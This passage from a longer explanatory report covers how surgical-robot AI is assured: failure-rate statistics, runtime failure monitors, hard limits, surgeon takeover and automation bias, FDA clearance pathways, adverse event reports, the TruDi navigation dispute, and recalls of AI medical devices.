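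Another objection to the comparison, from Cinà and colleagues, is that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways that users need to control. Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers need not choose between trials and explanations, since they can use explanations to discard implausible models before starting a slow and expensive trial. This use is sensible because a mistake at that stage wastes the developer's time but does not injure a patient. However, the explanations must be accurate enough that the developer does not reject good models along with bad ones.

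### Low failure rates and freedom from faults

Engineers had a similar debate about ordinary software. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare two ways of justifying trust in a program. Statistical testing estimates how often the program fails. Inspections and proofs instead try to establish that it contains no faults that matter. If P is the probability that the program is free of such faults, and θ is its failure rate per use if it is not, the chance that it completes T independent uses without a failure is

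P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but P stays the same, so over a long enough period, confidence that there are no faults matters more than a low failure rate. The table shows the chance of a lifetime without a failure if P is zero. The first three rows use Bertolino and Strigini's examples, and the last applies the same formula to an invented group of surgical robots.

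| System | Uses in its lifetime | If 1 use in 1,000 fails | If 1 in 10 million fails | If 1 in a billion fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | 99.9994% | 99.999994% |
| Flight-critical system on one type of airliner | 3.6 million | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |
| Surgical robots, all hospitals together | 100,000 | About 0 | 99% | 99.99% |

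If the robots failed on average once in 10,000 operations, they would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing all 100,000 operations without a failure. If there were a 90% probability that the software had no dangerous faults, the chance of no failures would be at least 90%, however many operations the robots performed.

Bertolino and Strigini consider such confidence plausible only in limited cases, such as a very simple, carefully checked program (a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, for example) or a program with a proof that it cannot fail in one particular way. A rule that stops an instrument at a marked boundary might qualify. A model that finds ducts would not, because developers already expect it to mislabel some images, and making the model readable would not remove those errors.

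Whether trial results are enough depends on the safety standard. A robot that only has to match surgeons can injure up to 230 patients in 100,000 operations and still meet the standard, so nobody needs to show that it is free of faults. A standard of no injuries over the robots' lifetime would require evidence that the recognition model is free of faults, and that evidence is not available.

Software that people can read also needs realistic tests. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test could have exposed it. The first Space Shuttle software had a start-up fault with a probability of more than 1 in 100. Both programs had these faults even though people had written them and could read them.

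### The same model, made readable

Comparing the robot's recognition model with a hypothetical readable version separates the effects of opacity from other problems. The readable version gives the same output for every image, but engineers can see which cues it uses and how it combines them. It would fail at the same rate and injure the same patients.

Some images would still be ambiguous. Suppose 100 patients produce practically identical frames, and the visible tube is the cystic duct in 90 of them and the main bile duct in 10. Any model naming the tube from the frame alone will be wrong in at least 10 cases. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that if two incompatible explanations fit all the observations, more observations of the same kind cannot settle which is right, even when the model's computation is transparent. The robot would need new information, for example from clearing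 more tissue or changing the camera angle.

Rare failures and small test sets would also remain problems. Engineers could read how the model handles a duct that joins from an unusual side, but they would still need patient data to learn how many people have one. A purely statistical demonstration would require just as many operations. Readability could reduce that number indirectly by giving assessors better grounds for confidence before the trial. In the earlier Bayesian example, 90% prior confidence cut the number by more than two thirds, but what assessors learned from reading the model would have to justify that confidence.

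Understanding the model would make its failures much easier to predict. If engineers saw that the model relied on the colour of the surrounding fat, they could warn hospitals whose cameras show colours differently and test those cameras first. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a case from cancer research in which this kind of knowledge helped. Poore and colleagues reported that models could detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Gihawi and colleagues later showed that many of the supposed microbial sequences were probably human. One warning sign, which could not be seen from the accuracy figures alone, was that the models had picked out microbes never reported in people, including some from extreme environments.

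A readable model would also help investigators find the cause of an injury. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan and colleagues call for surgical robots to keep a complete record of events so that a person can review what went wrong, and observe that black-box systems "defy easy causal analysis". If the model is opaque, investigators can replay the recorded images, see that it labelled the wrong duct, and alter the images to see how the output changes, but they may never find the cue responsible. With a readable model, they could look up the cue and search for other patients at risk from the same error.

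Understanding the model might save the most testing when it is updated. Engineers could compare the old and new versions directly and see what had changed. If the new version differed only in how it handles inflamed tissue, the manufacturer could keep the earlier results for other patients and focus new tests on people with inflamed gallbladders.

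## Catching errors during the procedure

Trials and inspection cannshow that a recognition model will never choose the wrong duct, so the rest of the system has to stop some of its errors before they injure the patient. Engineers can write rules, called hard limits, that block any movement beyond a certain force or position. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the model as it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A surgeon can also supervise the robot and take over.

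### Hard limits on position and force

Hard limits apply between the policy and the motors. The earlier rule, for example, stops the robot when its instrument comes within two millimetres of a marked boundary, and another might stop it when the measured force exceeds a maximum. These rules work the same way whatever movement the policy commands, so the policy's opacity does not matter here.

A position limit protects the patient only if the marked structure is where the software places it. In bone and brain surgery, software aligns a scan with the patient's body. Virtual boundaries depend on this alignment, as Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*. If the alignment is off by three millimetres, a robot that stays two millimetres from the marked boundary can still go one millimetre into the real structure.

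According to Cho and colleagues, current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking the alignment. One automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for. People who judged by eye how well X-ray images aligned with a scan could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to serve as a safeguard.

Boundaries are even harder to set for soft tissue. A gallbladder moves when an instrument pulls on it, so a boundary drawn on an earlier scan soon stops matching the organ. A learned model could redraw the boundary from live video, but the boundary would then depend on the same kind of model whose errors it was meant to guard against.

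A force limit can stop an instrument from pushing too hard on the liver, even without a map of the anatomy. But it does little to prevent clipping the wrong duct, because that takes no unusual force. Hard limits can also interrupt operations, as one did with the fourth rabbit in the appendix experiment.

### Training a monitor on successful runs

A monitor can check for a wider range of problems than a fixed limit can. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FoMo-FD and tests it on four tasks. In two simulated tasks, a robot picked up a needle or placed a ring over a post. In the other two, a real da Vinci research robot pulled back a piece of synthetic tissue or inserted a small tube called a shunt into another piece. The team trained a separate policy for each task by imitation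 learning, using 250 demonstrations per simulated task and 100 per real one.

FoMo-FD checks whether the camera picture changes as it should, given the robot's movements. If the policy commands a lift but the needle stays on the tissue, the picture may look ordinary even though it does not match the command. A monitor that checked each picture by itself could miss this failure.

The main part of FoMo-FD is a world model, a network trained to represent what should happen next. Its inputs are four recent compressed pictures and the four movements the policy commands after them. To compress each picture, an existing image network turns it into a set of features, and a second network reduces these to 2,048 numbers. The team trained the world model on the same successful demonstrations as the policy, so it needed no examples of failure.

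Several outcomes can be normal after the same movements, since tissue may fold one way or another. The world model therefore represents a range of outcomes, using a method called flow matching. During training, a program blends the real next picture (in compressed form) with random noise in varying proportions, and the network is fitted to give the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. In use, FoMo-FD follows this path backwards, from the picture the camera actually recorded to a point in the noise. Normal pictures should end near the centre of the noise, and abnormal ones farther out. The score is the squared distance from the centre,

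r = ‖ε / σ‖²

where ε is the end point of the backward path and σ is the spread of the noise. A high score means that the picture does not fit what usually follows those movements.

### Setting the threshold from 19 runs

The team still had to choose the score at which FoMo-FD raises an alarm. They used conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a small number of examples. For each task, they let the policy run until they had 19 successful runs, noted the highest score in each, and sorted these 19 peaks from lowest to highest. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a successful run at or below α, the method takes the peak at position

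⌈(19 + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 5%, this is the 19th position, so the threshold is simply the highest score in any of the 19 successful runs.

The 5% limit on false alarms holds however the scores are distributed. If a 20th successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance that the new run exceeds the other 19 and triggers a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. The limit applies to the average over possible sets of 19 runs, so an unlucky set could give a higher rate. The reasoning fails if conditions change, for example with a new camera or different tissue.

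This guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every run a random score could also meet it, because it would raise an alarm on about 5% of successful runs, but it would miss about 95% of failed runs. Only tests on failed runs can show how many failures a monitor catches.

Developers can instead set the threshold to limit missed failures, but they need examples of failure to do so. Pham and colleagues did this for a model that outlines surgical instruments. Their monitor combined the model's confidence with the outline's shape, how the outline changed from frame to frame, and image quality. With a single threshold, it missed 10% of failures overall but 50.5% of those in the most mildly degraded images. Separate thresholds for each level of degradation brought the miss rate close to 10% at every level, but in the mildest group they raised false alarms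 from 12.8% to 58.7% of correctly outlined frames, so often that a surgeon would soon switch the monitor off.

### How many failures FoMo-FD caught

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper, shifting the tissue or adding blood to the image. The other 90 happened without interference. The results in the table are for a camera on the robot's wrist. The team measured the policies' success rates in separate runs.

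| Task | Policy's successful runs | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup (simulated) | 10 of 20 | 118 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring over post (simulated) | 15 of 20 | 112 of 120 | 2 of 20 |
| Tissue retraction (real robot) | 20 of 20 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Shunt insertion (real robot) | 14 of 20 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| **All tasks** | **59 of 80** | **306 of 320 (95.6%)** | **2 of 80 (2.5%)** |

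With a wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 93.4% of failures and had a 4.7% false alarm rate, on average over four training runs. The result varied slightly with the random numbers used in training. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, FoMo-FD caught only 46.2% of failures, so a hospital could not assume that the wrist camera's result would hold for an endoscope.

Other kinds of monitor did much worse on the same runs. One based on disagreement between three policies caught 32.2% of failures. A general vision-language model, given a description of the task and its possible failures, caught 17.8% using the wrist camera and raised false alarms in 16.2% of successful runs. Without the robot's commands as input, FoMo-FD's detection rate fell to 83.4%.

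The 95.6% figure is probably too optimistic for real use, because most of the failures were deliberate. FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of those but only 87.8% (79 of 90) of the natural ones. It did worst when the policy failed to line up the ring with the post, catching 13 of 20 such failures. A ring slightly to one side may look much like a successful attempt until late in the movement, whereas a gripper that suddenly opens changes the image at once.

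The detection rate for natural failures is the better one for estimating how many failures would go unnoticed. The shunt policy failed in 6 of 20 runs, which suggests about 30 failures in 100 insertions. If FoMo-FD caught 87.8% of them, its pooled rate over several tasks, it would miss about 4. In the shunt task alone, it caught 8 of 10 natural failures. At that rate it would miss about 6 in 100 insertions, but ten runs are too few for a precise rate.

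Cutting unnoticed failures from 30% to about 4% is a large improvement, but 4% is still far too high for an action that could cause serious injury. A better policy would lower the rate further, but most alarms would then be false. Suppose a policy failed once in 1,000 runs and the monitor kept the same rates. Those 1,000 runs would produce about 25 false alarms and at most one real one, so a surgeon might well start to ignore the alarms.

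### What can happen in one second

FoMo-FD raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, counting only the failures it caught. The delay was 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on the tissue, 1.58 seconds when it misaligned the shunt, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

How dangerous a delay is depends on the instrument's speed:

distance travelled = speed × (time to detect the failure + time to respond)

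An instrument moving at an assumed 10 millimetres per second travels about a centimetre, on average, before the alarm sounds. To stay within a two-millimetre margin, it would have to move at no more than two millimetres per second, even if the robot stopped as soon as the alarm sounded. In the earlier gallbladder example, the clip took two seconds to close, so the alarm would sound, on average, when it was halfway through closing. With a longer delay, the clip could already be closed.

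An automatic stop is therefore safer than an alarm that relies on a person to react, at least while the instrument is moving freely. But stopping can also cause harm. Freezing may be right when the robot is holding a bleeding vessel, but if it freezes with a needle halfway through the tissue, the surgeon has to take over. FoMo-FD does not address recovery, unlike *SRT-H*, whose policy corrects some of its own mistakes.

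The vein-navigation predictor gave warnings about three seconds ahead in simulation, and it would allow more time if it worked as well on a real robot. A manufacturer could also make the robot pause before each clip or cut until the monitor has checked the last few seconds of video. The pauses would slow the operation, but each check would be finished before the robot did something irreversible.

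### Uncertainty as a reason to stop

Some models estimate their own uncertainty, so the robot can slow down or stop when uncertainty is high. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for a force sensor small enough for a catheter. The sensor has eight measuring points on four optical fibres. When a force bends the sensor, the wavelength of the light reflected at each point shifts, and the learned model converts the eight shifts into a force in three directions. Fibres can break in use, which removes some of the measurements.

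For each direction, the model gives both an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. The training program compares them with the true force y and minimises

½ [ log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

The training loss penalizes a large error heavily if σ is small, but it also penalizes a large σ. The best σ therefore matches the typical size of the error. The team hid measuring points at random during training, so the model also trained on cases with missing data.

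They then tested the model with four of the eight points missing. The robot could accept all readings or reject those whose uncertainty was above a threshold.

| Rule for accepting a reading | Share of readings accepted | Accepted readings within 0.02 newtons of the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | About 88% |
| Uncertainty below 0.044 newtons | 82% | 92.3% |
| Uncertainty below 0.022 newtons | 69% | 98.5% |

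A stricter threshold makes the accepted readings more reliable but leaves the robot without a usable reading more often. Even with the strictest rule, 1.5% of accepted readings were off by more than 0.02 newtons, about the weight of two grams. The sensor takes 100 readings a second, so roughly one reading per second would be off by more than that. An error just over 0.02 newtons may not matter, but a robot working near its force limit would need a margin for larger ones.

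Sun and colleagues used the two thresholds to define a normal state, a degraded state and a stop. They broke fibres on purpose while the sensor pressed on a live pig's liver. The system stayed in the normal state with two points lost, entered the degraded state with four and stopped with six. The states changed in a sensible order, but the reliability figures in the table come from bench tests.

Uncertainty worked much better here than for the instrument outlines that Pham and colleagues studied, where it was little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the force model receives a list of the missing measuring points, while an image model gets no such list when smoke hides a duct. But when Pham and colleagues switched to a different outlining model, uncertainty alone worked better than their own monitor. Opacity makes it hard to predict how well uncertainty will work for a given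 model, so a manufacturer has to test each combination of model and uncertainty estimate.

### How quickly a surgeon can take over

The best measurements of takeover time come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines it as the time from a car's takeover request to the driver's first conscious action on the steering wheel or brake. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers took much longer than average, so a system designed around the average would leave them too little time.

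In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci surgical console into a driving simulator. Fifteen people typed text messages with their heads outside the console until an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. They took control after 2.82 seconds on average in runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds in the others. How quickly they took control had no clear relation to collisions. In the last two of the four scenarios, however, participants who knew more about the scene around them collided less often. Practice improved their awareness of the scene but did not help them take control faster.

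The participants were drivers, and a surgeon already watching the instruments would probably react faster. But if a surgeon needed 2.7 seconds to react after FoMo-FD's average delay, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel 37 millimetres during the delay and reaction. The surgeon would also have to work out what had gone wrong. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) argues that every automated function should have a stated handover plan and clear rules about who may override it.

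In some emergencies, the team must first remove the robot from the patient. In simulated cardiac arrests described in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, undocking took 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another robot. Over three rounds of training, the time before the team began chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. Training can therefore speed up the response to an emergency, but it can't reverse a wrong cut that has already been made.

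### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A surgeon may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system has raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and says its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

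One of the clearest experiments involved 27 radiologists who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the results of this study, by Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
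|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reading a mammogram is different from watching a clip applier, but these results cast doubt on the earlier assumption that a supervising surgeon would stop nine out of ten wrong clips. If surgeons stopped only 45.5% of them, the recognition model would have to make no more than about one wrong identification in 4,400 actions, instead of one in 800.

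The effect is sometimes smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. It also reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more.

AI assistance can help some surgeons and hinder others. In a randomised study, surgeons watched videos of real injuries with or without an AI overlay that highlighted anatomy. For one video, *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* reports that surgeons without a specialist certificate recognised the injury more often with the overlay, while certified surgeons recognised it less often (70.4% with the overlay, 84.6% without). The drop among certified surgeons was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test overlays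 on experts as well as beginners.

Supervision could also weaken the skill it depends on. A surgeon who watches a robot place hundreds of clips places fewer by hand, yet has to take over in the hardest cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* does not expect every use of AI to cause such a loss, and it proposes testing whether surgeons still perform well after the guidance is removed. Nobody can yet run that test on surgeons who routinely supervise learned clipping policies, but hospitals that adopt such policies could regularly schedule operations without the robot and track the surgeons' results.

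### When several layers miss the same error

Adding layers seems to make a robot safe very quickly. Suppose a recognition model would cause one wrong clip in 800 actions, a monitor misses 10% of these errors, and a surgeon misses 10% of what remains. The patient would then receive a wrong clip once in 80,000 actions. But this calculation holds only if the monitor and the surgeon fail independently. In general,

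chance of a wrong clip = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses the error) × P(surgeon misses it, given that the monitor did)

The last factor may be much higher than the surgeon's average miss rate. Suppose a fifth of the model's errors occur in badly inflamed tissue, where the monitor and the surgeon each miss 46% of them, and each misses 1% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 4.2% of errors get past both instead of 1%, and the patient receives a wrong clip once in about 19,000 actions. If the surgeon missed every error that the monitor missed, the surgeon would add no protection and the rate would be one in 8,000.

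Failures that were hard to detect from one of FoMo-FD's two cameras were usually hard to detect from the other. The wrist camera missed 14 of the 320 failures. The fixed camera caught 46% of all failures, so if the two were independent, it should have caught six or seven of those 14. Combining the cameras raised the total caught only from 306 to 308.

The monitor and the policy it checks also use the same image network, the same cameras and the same set of demonstrations from one operator. If the image network discards a detail that distinguishes two ducts, neither the policy nor the monitor can use it. Because both are opaque, nobody can list the details they both miss. FoMo-FD did catch all 40 failures with simulated blood on the image, so a monitor that shares the policy's camera can still detect some of the policy's errors.

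A surgeon may also watch less closely because a monitor is running, and assume that all is well when it gives no warning. The surgeon is then less likely to catch errors the monitor misses. Hard limits can fail along with the policy if both depend on the same faulty alignment between scan and patient.

Manufacturers can make shared failures less likely by basing the layers on different information. A force sensor still works when smoke covers the camera, and a dye that makes the bile ducts glow could give the surgeon evidence that the recognition model did not use. But adding monitors usually increases false alarms. When Huang and colleagues added a second monitor that looked for unusual images, the wrist-camera system caught 97.2% of failures instead of 95.6%, but the false alarm rate rose from 2.5% to 3.8%.

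The safest way to estimate the combined protection is to test all the layers together. A manufacturer could create dangerous errors on practice tissue and count how many get past the monitor, the limits and the surgeon. If about 300 errors were all caught, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get past all three layers. The test errors would need to resemble those the robot makes by itself, since FoMo-FD missed natural failures about nine times as often as deliberate ones.

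## Reading the error record from clinical use

If an error gets past the hard limits, the monitor and the surgeon, it may appear in regulators' records of devices in use. These records cover far more patients than any laboratory test, but they are easy to misread. To work out a failure rate from them, a reader has to know what counted as an error, how many times people used the device, and whether anyone found the cause. It also helps to know how much testing the device had before it went on sale.

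### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most AI devices reach US hospitals through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. This pathway does not require prospective tests on people, so many AI devices go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). A device without a suitable predicate can take the De Novo pathway, where the manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate.

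A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Suppose the FDA cleared a system that shows a surgeon's instruments on a scan, then a second that also draws a route, then a third that uses a learned model to label the anatomy. Each step looks small, but it's possible that nobody tested any of the three on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence pass down such chains. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices cite predicates with no AI in them (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026).

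The figure of three in that title refers to effects on patients' health, a demanding test. More devices have some evidence that they perform their task. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Another 218 had none, and the information was missing for the other 180.

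The pathway makes sense for a small change to a device that engineers understand well, because a new trial would take time and reveal little. It makes less sense for learned models, because a reviewer cannot tell from a new model's weights which patients it will fail on.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that may want to retrain its model after clearance can avoid a new application for each version by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that follows it. The agency finalised its guidance on AI devices at the end of 2024, and TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* notes that the recommendations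 are non-binding.

Such a plan is only as good as the test it contains. Suppose the maker of the gallbladder robot may release a retrained recognition model if it makes no wrong identifications in 300 stored operations. By the rule of three, a model that passes could still fail in up to 1% of operations, ten times the allowed rate of 10 in 10,000. A reviewer has to notice this before authorising the plan, because the FDA will not examine each version afterwards.

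FDA reviewers may have less time to notice problems with AI devices. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the unit that tested these devices had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, then lost about 15 to layoffs and departures. Its staff used to try to "break" a manufacturer's model by running it in varied clinical situations. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff, and two former employees said that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The US health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting specialists. Nobody has shown that a particular unsafe device got through because of the staffing losses.

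### What adverse event reports count

An adverse event report is a notice to a regulator that a device malfunctioned or that a patient came to harm while it was in use. In the US, manufacturers and hospitals have legal duties to report, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year. The data in its public database of reports, MAUDE, are moving to a new system in 2026.

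The number of reports can differ from the number of failures because some failures are never reported and a single incident can produce several reports. Reports can be filed without proof that the device caused the harm, and they come without the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. For these reasons, the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* warns that reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it.

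Error reports are easier to interpret when the number of operations is also known, as a study of older robots shows. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, before learned models reached surgical robots. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The study found an average of 83.4 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic operations, or about 1 in 1,200. That rate stayed fairly steady while the use of robots grew quickly, so the rising count of reports alone could have wrongly suggested that the robots were becoming more dangerous.

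Even this rate leaves out most surgical harm. In the Medicare data of Mullens and colleagues, bile duct injuries alone affected 720 in 100,000 patients after robotic gallbladder removal, nearly nine times the reported rate for all injuries and deaths in all robotic operations. The patients and years differ, but the gap also exists because there may be no device problem to report when a surgeon steers a working robot to the wrong duct.

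But if a learned policy chose the duct, the same cut would be a device failure, and reports could rise even if fewer patients were injured. The rate from 2000 to 2013 is therefore a baseline for malfunctions such as broken instruments and electrical faults, but a poor one for wrong decisions by software.

### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known dispute over AI in the operating room concerns TruDi, a system from Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson. TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. It is not a robot, because the surgeon holds the instruments, but a wrong position on the screen can misdirect the surgeon much as a wrong label can misdirect a robot.

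Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to a surgical device. In the roughly three years before that, according to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From then until November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the location of an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain.

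Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023, using a balloon to widen a sinus opening. Fernihough alleges in her suit that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems, and that the company rushed the technology to market with a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material secret. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

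Both suits were still under way in February 2026, and neither appears to have ended in a verdict or settlement by early December. The one detailed public ruling is older and concerns only access to evidence.

The 80% figure would mean little even if it were proved, because it could be the share of anatomical structures or pixels that the software labelled correctly, or the share of suggested routes that a surgeon accepted. The same figure would mean different effects on patients in each case. A goal set during development may also differ from the accuracy of the product that hospitals received.

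### Why the TruDi counts cannot settle the matter

There were eight reports in three years. At that rate, there would have been about 11 in the next four years, but there were at least 100, which is far too many to be chance. Either surgeons used the system more, people became more likely to report problems, or the system became less reliable. More than one of these may be true.

The number of operations matters most, but Reuters does not report it. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of this number. In every row, surgeons used the system 2,000 times a year before the AI was added, which gives 13 reports per 10,000 operations.

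| Operations per year after AI was added | Reports per 10,000 operations | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 125 | Nine times higher |
| 10,000 | 25 | Nearly twice as high |
| 18,750 | 13 | The same |
| 40,000 | 6 | Less than half |

Use would have had to grow about ninefold to explain the whole increase. That is a large rise, but new products often start in a few hospitals and spread. Integra presumably knows how many systems it has sold and could narrow the range considerably by publishing the number of operations.

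Reporting habits can change too. When Acclarent recalled part of the system in 2023, it asked hospitals by letter to report any problems, and such a request can prompt complaints that staff would not otherwise have made. Law firms now advertise for patients, as in Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, which may raise later counts further. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says that the reports are not intended for evaluating changes in event rates, which is how a before-and-after comparison uses them.

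A wrong position can also have possible causes other than the AI. In March 2019, before the AI was introduced, Acclarent recalled suction instruments because poor calibration made the system show their tips at the wrong angle, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of the FDA's record. In November 2021, just after the AI was announced, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments for calibration errors. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results. The lot numbers appear to run from March 2019 to July 2021, so many of these instruments probably predate the AI. In October 2025, Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because certain combinations of parts could make the system miss its accuracy specification (RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025)).

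The September 2023 recall points more towards software. The screen showed the tip of two models of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and the remedy as a new software version. It covers 141 systems and does not mention AI. Both lawsuits concern balloon procedures, so this fault may be unrelated to them.

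It is also unclear whether the learned part of TruDi could have caused a position error. An Acclarent post describes machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Showing where an instrument is seems to be a separate function. But an update that adds one function can damage another, so adding AI could have made the system less reliable even if the model worked perfectly. An investigator would have to test for both errors in the model and faults the update introduced elsewhere.

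The product could still be at fault. A jump from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate. Integra says no credible evidence shows a causal link, but that could be because nobody has collected the evidence that could show one.

### Reports and recalls across AI devices

Reuters also searched the FDA's reports for products on the agency's list of 1,357 AI devices. It found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The 1,401 reports average about 290 a year, or one in every 7,000 that the FDA receives.

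This small share does not show that the models are accurate. About 78% of the listed devices are for radiology, where a model's typical error is to overlook something in an image. If the doctor overlooks it too, nobody knows there is anything to report. Some of the other 1,286 reports may also involve AI, because a nurse who sees a wrong result may not know whether a sensor, the software or a user caused it. Conversely, a report about an AI device may concern a broken cable, and a report that mentions software may concern ordinary code.

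Recalls are better documented because the manufacturer has to give a reason. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one fault shared by four devices could count four times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls.

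Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. These are shares of recalls, so they don't show what fraction of AI devices were recalled in their first year or whether AI devices are recalled more often than others. Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new. Their number has doubled since 2022, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had an early recall.

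The letter includes an analysis that allows for this by following each device only for as long as it had been on the market. The table is calculated from the results of that analysis.

| Time since clearance | Devices with a first recall in this period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7% | 0.9% |

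The first year is still the riskiest, by a factor of about two. Lee, Kramer and colleagues conclude that the 510(k) process may miss early failures. Early recalls could also happen because manufacturers and hospitals watch new products more closely, but the fault was present either way when patients were treated that year.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in this study, and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The letter suggests that investors may press public companies to launch quickly. Large companies probably also sell more units to more hospitals, so their faults have more chances to be discovered. A spokesperson for the health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the letter's numbers.

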